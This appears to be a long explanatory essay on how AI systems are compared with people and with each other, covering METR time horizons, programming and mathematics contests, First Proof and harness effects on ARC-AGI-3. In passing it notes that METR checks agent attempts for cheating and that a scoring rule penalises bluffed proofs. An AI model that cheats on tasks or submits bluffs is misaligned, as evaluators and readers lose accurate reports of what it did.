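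Unlimited tokens probably favour the models. A Researcher who thinks harder before each experiment may need fewer experiments, and a model can think a great deal while an experiment runs. *TasteVal* tested this by making an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, and its total cost by 53%. The interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance, but multipliers also rose as the model moved from low to medium to maximum effort. Unlimited tokens are acceptable for a claim about the best use of scarce processors, but they would be a flaw in a claim that the model has better judgement than a person who has thought for the same length of time, though it is unclear how to compare thinking time between a model and a person.

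The cost of an attempt includes wages at $119 an hour, processor time at $2.50 an hour and the fees for every model involved. The experts' average cost, minus $100 for the processor, would pay for at most about 76 hours of work, so on average they worked far less than the 120 hours of calendar time.

At these prices, an expert's attempt cost as much as 32 attempts by Opus 5.5. Matching money instead of processor time would have let the model make all 32 and submit the one with the best score on the practice data. *TasteVal* suggests that agents could do significantly better with equal money. How much better depends on whether the extra attempts would produce new ideas or repeat old ones, as in METR's orchard analogy. There is some reason to expect repetition, because none of the 540 official model submissions that *TasteVal* classified contained a truly new component. However, none of the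 experts' submissions did either.

Price is also a poor measure of effort while harnesses are still changing. In early trials, a small change in how the harness stored and reused text cut the Researcher's model fees to about a fifth without affecting performance.

The apparent speed of progress depends on which of two METR metrics is used. By the compute multiplier, the best models have doubled their advantage every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. *TasteVal* also uses the score-at-fixed-spending metric, which compares final scores after the full 40 hours. By that metric, the doubling time has been 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends come from the same attempts. Recent models reach an expert's level much sooner than older ones did, while their final level has risen more steadily.

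All of these results come from tasks that gave a clear practice score after every experiment, feedback that researchers often lack. When *TasteVal* withheld the scores and the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts did not attempt this harder version, so their performance might have dropped too.

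### How METR turns human time into a measure of AI

RE-Bench, the speedrun and *TasteVal* each compare two sides on a handful of tasks. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, covers many more tasks and uses human time differently, as a measure of difficulty. An agent with a two-hour horizon is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the agent itself works.

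As METR describes the method, it has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average and usually receive the same instructions and tools as the agents.
2. It gives each task a length, which is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates by experts or times from its own quality checks.
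3. An agent attempts each task six times. METR checks the attempts for cheating and for signs that the agent ran out of tokens.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. If β is 1, doubling the length halves the odds of success. An agent with a horizon of eight hours would then have even odds on an eight-hour task, odds of two to one on a four-hour task and odds of four to one on a two-hour task. Four to one is an 80% chance, so this agent's 80% time horizon is only two hours. Someone who needs reliable work should look at the second figure.

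An agent that averages 50% on a set of tasks can succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. A GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's time horizon doesn't match the budgets of agents and people. METR aims to give agents enough tokens that more would not help, and it does not require them to cost less than a person. This was harmless when agents stopped improving long before they had spent as much as a person would cost. METR now acknowledges that the budget matters when an agent is still making progress at that level of spending, which is one reason it proposed the expenditure horizon.

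### The people who failed

The second step uses only successful human attempts, which can make a task look easier than it is. Suppose five people try a task. One finishes in two hours, one in eight, and three give up after ten. The geometric mean of the two successful times is √(2 × 8) = 4, so it counts as a four-hour task, although most of the people failed to finish it in ten hours.

This makes agents look worse in two ways. An agent that succeeds gets credit for a four-hour task, though a longer length might be fairer. It also has to meet the 50% standard, though only two of the five people solved the task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing an agent's reliability with that of people on tasks of the same length, instead of with a fixed 50%. An agent that solved the task 45% of the time would then count as better than the people, but METR's method would place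 the task just beyond its horizon.

According to that article, METR replied that the people had too little incentive to finish long tasks. A contractor who stops after a few hours may be able to solve the problem but see no reason to continue. Counting that contractor as a failure would understate what people can do and make the agents look better by comparison.

That is a good reason not to read the human failure rate as a measure of ability, but a weaker reason to leave out failed attempts altogether, because someone who gives up after ten hours has still shown that ten hours was not enough. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so a ten-hour horizon would become roughly 13 to 15 hours.

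However, METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long experts take at their own jobs, because its contractors come to each task without background knowledge. An employee who already knew the code would finish sooner. METR therefore recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. The horizons would also be off by a factor of 2.3, according to ErnestScribbler, if METR's contractors were systematically faster or slower than intended by as much as individuals typically differ.

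The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. He could not test for one possible bias, that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, it would have underestimated the length of long tasks more than short ones, which could change the trend.

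Even if an estimated doubling time is correct, some doublings of the time horizon can be harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between human time and difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Above that, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the rapid early growth in time horizons, but recent models are well past that range.

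### The results of November 2026

Long tasks are the most expensive to test on people, and METR has had trouble finding enough of them. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newest evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR added tasks that it expects to take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities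 were still improving exponentially. Newsroom America puts the pace on METR's earlier chart at a doubling every four months.

Models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding, and Newsroom America gives two examples. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

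The two examples support different claims. The grading of arguments compares the models with people directly, because people did the same work. The test designs were judged against the standards of METR's staff and were not good enough to use, which is what METR needs to know before it hands over such work. Measuring how far the models are behind people would also require knowing how many useful designs a researcher produces with the same time and money.

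## Entering AI in programming and mathematics contests

An AI developer can enter a system in an existing contest instead of recruiting people and choosing a budget. The organisers write new problems, set the time limit, judge the answers and attract strong contestants who want to win. But they wrote the rules for people, and those rules can fail to fix the same conditions for a machine.

| Condition | What the rules usually fix | What they can leave open for an AI entrant |
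|---|---|---|
| Time | The length of the session | How many copies work at once, and on what hardware |
| Submissions | How many answers the judge accepts | How many answers the system writes and discards first |
| Tools | Programming languages, computers and notes | Whether the model can run code or search |
| Help | No contact with outsiders | Whether staff translate the problems, restart a run or choose an answer |
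| Grading | A jury or an automatic judge | Whether the same judges mark the AI's work |
| Failure | Contestants who do badly still appear in the results | Whether a developer mentions an entry that failed |

### Fifty submissions or ten thousand

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. In 2024, contestants had ten hours to solve six problems, each divided into subtasks, and could submit up to 50 programs for each problem. Only the best result on each subtask counted, so a wrong submission did not lower a contestant's score.

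OpenAI's entry was o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training in programming. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. It ran them on test inputs it had generated, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups and submitted the most promising programs.

| System | Submissions for each problem | Score out of 600 |
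|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, its own selection method | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, tested after the contest | 50 | 395.64 |

o1-ioi finished at the 49th percentile with 50 submissions, but passed the gold medal threshold of about 360 points with 10,000.

The higher score shows that o1-ioi could write programs good enough for gold, but not that it could have won gold, because finding the right program is part of the contest, and with 10,000 submissions the official judge did that for it. The limit of 50 submissions per problem also restricts o1-ioi far more than it restricts a student. A student who divided the ten hours equally would have 100 minutes for each problem and would have to submit a program every two minutes to reach the limit, while o1-ioi had to discard more than 99% of its programs to stay within it.

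OpenAI's later model o3 made the argument about the relaxed limit much less important. It wrote 1,024 programs for each problem, submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation, and comfortably passed the gold boundary. In 2025 an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 students at the IOI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

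Extra candidate programs help even under a submission limit. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a score of 439.28 on the 2025 IOI problems with up to 2,000 candidates, and 507.66 with up to 5,000. It describes its method as following the official rules, but it allows up to 50 rounds of submission for each subtask. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) gives the olympiad's limit as 50 submissions for a whole problem, which can have up to twelve subtasks. A system that used its full allowance on every subtask would therefore have made many more submissions than a student is allowed.

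### The programming finals of 2025 and 2026

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams. Three students share one workstation, and judges rank teams by how many problems they solve and how fast, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest*. At the 2025 World Finals, teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10.

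The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system received the problems in the standard PDF, had the same five hours as the students and sent its programs to an official judge. An OpenAI researcher told Willison (2025) that the system could run code but had no internet access. Gemini competed remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the students.

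The number of workers was harder to match. Students who share a workstation must take turns at the keyboard, whereas an AI system can write many programs at once. OpenAI also used more than one model. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the hardest one on its ninth submission. The result is good evidence that OpenAI's system could solve more problems in five hours than a student team, but it doesn't show the cost.

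AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs a championship with two divisions. In the algorithm division, contestants look for exact solutions. In the heuristic division, they write a program for a problem that has no practical perfect solution, and keep trying to improve its score. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) set one problem for ten hours and required at least five minutes between submissions. The wait limited contestants to about 120 submissions, but didn't limit how many programs they could write and test in between.

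OpenAI, which also sponsored the event, entered a model that ran for the full ten hours without human help. It led for most of the contest, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that he won by about 9.5% and was "completely exhausted" afterward. The AI might have won a shorter final, and Dębiak might have been too tired to keep his lead in a much longer one. One narrow win on one problem could not show which side was better at such tasks in general.

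For its ordinary heuristic contests, AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025) restricted uses of AI in which people do very little and the result depends mainly on computing resources. In *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs*, the company considers giving every contestant the same official AI service with a fixed credit limit. This would give people who use such tools equal AI budgets, but an AI company's own entry would need a separate limit. Sakana AI, a Japanese company whose agent won one of these contests against 804 people, reported spending about $1,300 on computing, so readers can at least judge that cost.

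The organisers extended the 2026 heuristic final to two days and chose a problem they thought would favour people. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), contestants could not submit between 10 pm and 8 am, but that rule alone would not stop a system from working while people slept. The final ranking used only each contestant's last submission, tested on new inputs, so nobody could win by submitting repeatedly until one program got lucky.

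In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems in seven hours and scored 8,300 points. The best of the 12 people scored 4,300, and no person solved more than three problems. The system had no internet access, and a small harness let it use more computing power during the contest. It took hours to solve two of the problems. A year earlier, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter this division.

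### The mathematics olympiad, from three days to four and a half hours

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students work alone with pen and paper on six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each proof can earn up to seven points. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) quotes the regulations, which award medals by rank, normally to no more than half the contestants, with a ratio of about 1:2:3 between gold, silver and bronze. Gold medalists are therefore roughly the top twelfth of that year's students.

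In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the olympiad's problems. People first translated the problems into a formal language so a proof checcould verify each step. The programs solved four problems and scored 28 points, enough for silver and one point short of gold. They solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds and another within minutes, but needed up to three days for the other two. If those two slower solutions missed the students' time limit, the programs would have scored only 14 points under that limit, two below the bronze boundary.

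The translation was a smaller advantage than the extra time, because people did not help find the proofs. But it meant that year's system did not have to understand the question as written, which a student has to do.

Both obstacles disappeared in 2025. OpenAI said in an announcement quoted in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* that its model read the official problem statements and wrote ordinary proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also worked from the original text within the time limit. Each system solved five problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal.

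| Entry | Time allowed | Who marked the proofs | Score out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Up to three days for a problem | Two mathematicians from outside the company | 28 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Two 4.5-hour sessions | The olympiad's graders | 35 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Two 4.5-hour sessions | Three former medallists | 35 |
| RedNote, 2026 | Until a deadline, after the students' exam | The olympiad's graders | 42 |

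Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO* (2025) points out that an olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 olympiad had only one hard problem, which was exceptionally hard. Neither AI system solved it. Both scored 35 points, as did 46 of the 72 students who won gold. The contest could show that the systems handled easy and medium problems, but it could show little about how they would do on harder ones.

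### Tao's team leader

Terence Tao, a mathematician who won an olympiad gold medal himself, warned on the social network Mastodon against comparing such results directly, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports. He asked readers to imagine that the leader of a national team could change the exam for the team's six students:

- They have several days for each problem instead of a few hours.
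- The leader rewrites the problems in a form they find easier.
- They may use calculators, textbooks, proof checkers or the internet.
- All six work on the same problem and share their progress.
- The leader steers them away from approaches that won't work.
- The leader submits only the best of their six solutions.
- If none is good enough, the team withdraws and nobody hears that it took part.

The students still write every solution under these changed rules. But Tao argued that someone who would miss a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold under some of the changed ones.

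A calculation shows how much choosing the best solution can raise a score. A student who has a 40% chance of solving each problem and earns nothing for a failed attempt averages about 17 points, below the 2025 bronze boundary of 19. If six such students work independently and the leader can recognise a correct proof, the chance that at least one solves a given problem is 95%, and the team averages 40 points. Real students would gain less, because they tend to get stuck on the same problems.

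The 2024 entry benefited from the first two changes on Tao's list. The 2025 entries did not, but a model can still make many attempts in parallel within an ordinary time limit. The conditions OpenAI listed in its announcement do not include how many attempts the model made or how it chose among them. Scientific American compares this kind of selection to several students working separately and then handing in only their best solution.

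Tao's argument is about comparisons and doesn't make the proofs any less correct. But silent withdrawal also weakens the claim that a system can solve such problems reliably. If ten companies try an olympiad in private and only the two that win gold announce it, the public sees two successes in two attempts. Tao therefore said that he would not comment on companies' self-reported results unless they had disclosed their methods before the contest.

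### Who may announce a medal

OpenAI announced its 2025 result on the day of the closing ceremony. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* quotes a post saying that the olympiad had asked AI companies to wait a week so that they would not overshadow the students, and that OpenAI had not even waited for the ceremony. The post also quoted a grader who said that the jury and graders generally considered this "rude and inappropriate". Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that an organiser had asked the company to wait until the ceremony was over, and that it had done so. OpenAI had not arranged for the olympiad to test its model, so it may not have received the longer request.

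Google DeepMind waited to announce its result until the olympiad's graders had marked its proofs. Particle News' *Google and OpenAI Claim Unofficial Gold at Math Olympiad Prompting Benchmarking Debate* reports that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, criticised OpenAI for announcing before the experts had finished their review. His colleague Thang Luong added that only the organisers had the official marking guidelines, and that losing a single point would have meant silver instead of gold. OpenAI answered that three former medallists had independently marked each proof and agreed it was correct.

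Luong's objection would matter more if the proofs had contained gaps. A complete and correct proof earns seven points under any sensible scheme, and OpenAI published its proofs. Marks for incomplete proofs are less predictable. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, describes a process in which team leaders argue for their students' marks and the graders act rather like prosecutors, which an AI company skips if it chooses its own graders.

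Official marking also covers only the proofs. The olympiad said it could judge them but could not confirm how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. TechRepublic called Google DeepMind's score "officially certified", but Particle News reports that the organisers regarded both companies' results as unofficial. *IMO 2025* (2025), by a volunteer who helped to set and grade that year's problems, describes claims of official grading as misrepresentations and asks for an outside arbiter.

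Another contest, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, has since written rules that address several of these complaints. Under the rules (IOAI, 2026), a jury verifies AI entries and indicates which ones it could check. Models that the public cannot use receive a ranking but no award, and only the organisers may state how the models compare with people.

By July 2026 the mathematics olympiad seemed too easy to separate the best models. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote, earned all 42 points. Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 students earned one. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, explains that companies received the problems after the students' exam, had to meet a deadline and could not help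 their models. It adds that an American investor gave the problems to four other leading models and reported 42 points for each, though his test was informal.

### First Proof: a test with research problems

Olympiad problems are designed for teenagers to solve in an afternoon. *First Proof* (2026), by a group of research mathematicians, calls contest questions an artificial domain and instead uses problems that came up in the contributors' own research. The contributors had solved these problems but not published the solutions, so models could not have seen the answers during training.

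In the first round, in February 2026, the group published ten problems and let anyone attempt them for a week, without formal grading. This format allowed several of the changes on Tao's list. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that its staff sometimes suggested retrying promising strategies, asked for clearer proofs after experts commented, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation.

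For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, set these terms:

- Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them, with no further human input.
- It could use only publicly available models, and the organisers could publish its code and logs.
- It could use as many tokens as it liked, but had to record them.

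Thirty mathematicians marked the proofs without knowing which system had written them, and at least two marked each proof. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees counted an error as minor if they were confident that a specialist could fix it without a second review.

| System | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 |
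| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil and the UCLA system were harnesses built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, so the table also shows what the harnesses added. ProofCouncil passed one more problem than ChatGPT at 27 times the cost, while the UCLA system cost even more and passed the same number.

Technical faults made this comparison less even. Errors in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil without an answer to the sixth problem. ChatGPT's answer passed, but it came from a separate retry. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed too. Timeouts also damaged Momus's run.

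The choice of problems made the test harder for AI than a random sample of research questions. Before the test, contributors tried their problems on several models with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none of the ten that remained. But every problem had a proof of at most eight pages, and some resembled published work. Three systems solved the second problem by adapting a proof that its contributor had published for a similar question.

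Husain (2026) treated the results as a human victory in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*, but no person sat the test. The contributors had each solved their own problem with no deadline, and the organisers accepted only solved problems, so the human score was 100% by design. For a matched human baseline, other mathematicians would have had to attempt the same ten problems in 24 hours, and they would probably have solved very few outside their own fields.

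The contributors' effort also did not predict how difficult a problem would be for AI. The sixth problem had taken two mathematicians four to five months, although they were pursuing a broader question and did not start with the exact statement. ChatGPT proved it for $11. The fourth problem had taken its contributor about two weeks at a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it.

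For the third round, in October 2026, the organisers kept the 24-hour limit and the ban on human help but changed the scoring. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong proof could now lose points, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero on correctness. The penalty discourages systems from submitting bluffs that somebody then has to read. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege declined to answer five problems. The improvement since June is striking, but the two rounds used different problems and scoring rules, so the difference in scores does not measure progress exactly.

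### What a medal shows about research

A medal shows that a system can find and write a difficult proof or program when someone has stated the problem precisely and knows that a solution of reasonable length exists. Researchers usually lack that assurance. They also have to choose a question worth answering and often invent the concepts needed to state it. First Proof doesn't test these skills either. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

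In the same year as the perfect olympiad scores, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave each model one attempt at each of 68 unsettled conjectures, with a nominal budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, or 3%, and four other models settled none. GPT-6 Astra had an advantage because the evaluators did not yet know its prices and used those of an older model. Its unsuccessful attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each.

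Yet AI has settled famous open problems. Husain mentions that in May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved an 80-year-old question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI systems have since proved other major results. These successes are much stronger evidence than any medal that AI can do original mathematics. They don't show how often it succeeds, because developers choose which problems to try, can spend much more than $300 and need not report failures. The 3% is a success rate, but only for one set of conjectures and one budget.

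The harness can also determine whether a model succeeds at research. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a search for an algebraic proof of a known theorem in geometry. Three mathematicians had tried GPT-6 Astra Pro in its ordinary chat window and failed, even after many rounds of guidance. A harness called Pharos then ran GPT-6 Astra for almost 20 hours without human help and found a proof. It established 273 intermediate facts, four of which the final proof used. With hints from experts at the start, Pharos found the same proof in under 12 hours. A mathematician who tried only the chat window would have concluded that the problem was beyond the model.

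## Comparing AI models under different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts

The harness can determine how well a model does, so a comparison of two models in different harnesses may mostly compare the harnesses. Differences in the prompt or the number of attempts can skew a comparison in the same way. Developers publish many of these comparisons when they release a model, and they choose the conditions for both models.

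### Thirty-two chains of reasoning against five examples

In December 2023, Google reported that its new model Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google also said that Gemini Ultra was the first model to beat human experts on the test, where their estimated score was 89.8%.

The two models were tested under different conditions. GPT-4 saw five sample questions with answers and then gave one answer to each test question. Gemini Ultra wrote 32 chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them agreed, the system used their most common answer, and otherwise it used the model's single most likely response. Google's technical report on Gemini gave the scores of both models under both methods.

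| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 points |
| 32 chains of reasoning | 90.0% | 87.3% | +2.7 points |

On MMLU, Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 by 2.7 points when both models voted among 32 chains of thought, and lost by 2.7 points when both were given five examples and answered once. The 3.6-point lead in the headline came from comparing Gemini Ultra's score under the first method with GPT-4's score under the second. Google developed the voting method, and its rule for when to trust the vote made a large difference to Gemini Ultra, which would have scored 85.0% instead of 90.0% with a plain vote. Both models are long out of date, and current models score too close to the top of MMLU for the test to rank them.

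A similar dispute arose in February 2025 over Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The company published a chart in which two versions of Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Grok's scores included the gain from taking the most common of 64 answers, but the chart gave o3-mini-high's score with a single answer and omitted its score with 64. TechCrunch reported that both versions of Grok 3 scored lower than o3-mini-high when each model gave one answer.

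Voting, which takes the most common answer from many attempts, can raise a score a great deal. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time. It scores 40% with one attempt, but the right answer will almost always win a vote among 64 attempts. Voting lowers the score on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. Those charts compared OpenAI's own models with each other, and his reply did not include the missing score. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody outside the companies knew how much computing power was used to get each score.

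### Three ways to assign harnesses

A designer who wants to avoid such disputes can choose among three designs.

With a common harness, every model gets the same prompts, tools, memory and limits, so a difference in scores should come from the models. This design is also cheap and easy to inspect. It is used by Game Arena, a platform where AI models play chess and other games against each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that the harnesses are open source and that every pair of models plays over a hundred matches. But a common harness can still favor some models. It may remove something that one developer trained its models to rely on, or set a token limit that constrains one model more than another.

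In a best-effort comparison, each model runs in the best harness its developer can provide. The result shows what a customer could get from each company, but not which model is better, because one developer may have spent far more on its harness. This kind of comparison works best when each developer sets up its own entry. That didn't happen in Stockfish's 2017 match against AlphaZero, where DeepMind, AlphaZero's developer, set up both programs.

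A crossed design runs every model in every harness, which shows whether the ranking depends on the harness. For models A and B in harnesses 1 and 2, the difference between their gains is

I = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁).

If I is zero, changing the harness does not change the gap between the models. The two methods in the MMLU table form a small crossed design, with Gemini Ultra as A. I is (90.0 − 83.7) − (87.3 − 86.4) = 5.4 points. This is more than Gemini Ultra's initial deficit of 2.7 points, so the ranking reversed.

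Crossed designs are expensive. Testing ten models with each of five harnesses takes fifty sets of runs. Averaging the results across harnesses can also mislead. If four of the five harnesses suit one company's models, those models will probably score higher on average, even though each company's customers would use only the harness that works best for them.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the deleted reasoning

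ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A score of 100% means completing every level at least that efficiently. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

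The foundation's standard harness was deliberately simple and the same for every company. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with this harness on the semi-private games, which the foundation does not publish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes the low score to two features of the harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of that record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

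OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use these settings because its own products do.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied that standard conditions without provider-specific settings keep the comparison fair. It was also disputed whether the foundation had connected to OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features of Anthropic's. If it had, the models were tested under less similar conditions than the common harness suggested.

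When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort. Four of these follow.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

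The provider adapter keeps the model's reasoning between actions and uses compaction. GPT-6 Astra did better with this adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 in the standard harness. In the standard harness, the model did worse with low effort than with none, possibly because a model with private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in visible notes, which that harness keeps.

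ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down, and the foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. This is a reasonable test but a poor basis for comparing a model with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

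Early news coverage mixed the two conditions. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still a large improvement. Willison noted that there was no comparison with Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5, because it had no published result.

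By November, both companies had newer models. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the standard harness. These scores support only one ranking, which puts Fable 5.2 ahead of Astra in the standard harness. The order is the same if Fable 5.2 scored 79%, the figure the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had given earlier. Astra's 100% isn't comparable with Fable 5.2's 81.2% because only Astra kept its reasoning in those runs.

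Readers needed Fable 5.2's score with an adapter for comparison, and ARC Prize's *Results* probably provides it. Its table lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% without naming the harness. This is very likely an adapter score, because it is far above Fable's standard score and because the table's figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 97.46%, matches the adapter score that Faisal reports.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
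|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The order of the top two reverses, as it did on MMLU. The three models also go from 31 points apart in the standard harness to less than 3 points apart with adapters. A company that plans to use the adapters could treat the models as nearly equal on such games and would need a harder test to tell them apart.

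This is still not a fully crossed design, because each company's adapter stores reasoning in a form outsiders cannot read, so nobody can run Claude with OpenAI's stored reasoning. Third-party harnesses can fill that gap. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, ran models from both companies in Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 38.3% with OpenAI's preferred settings, so a "best" harness is only the best that anyone has tried so far.

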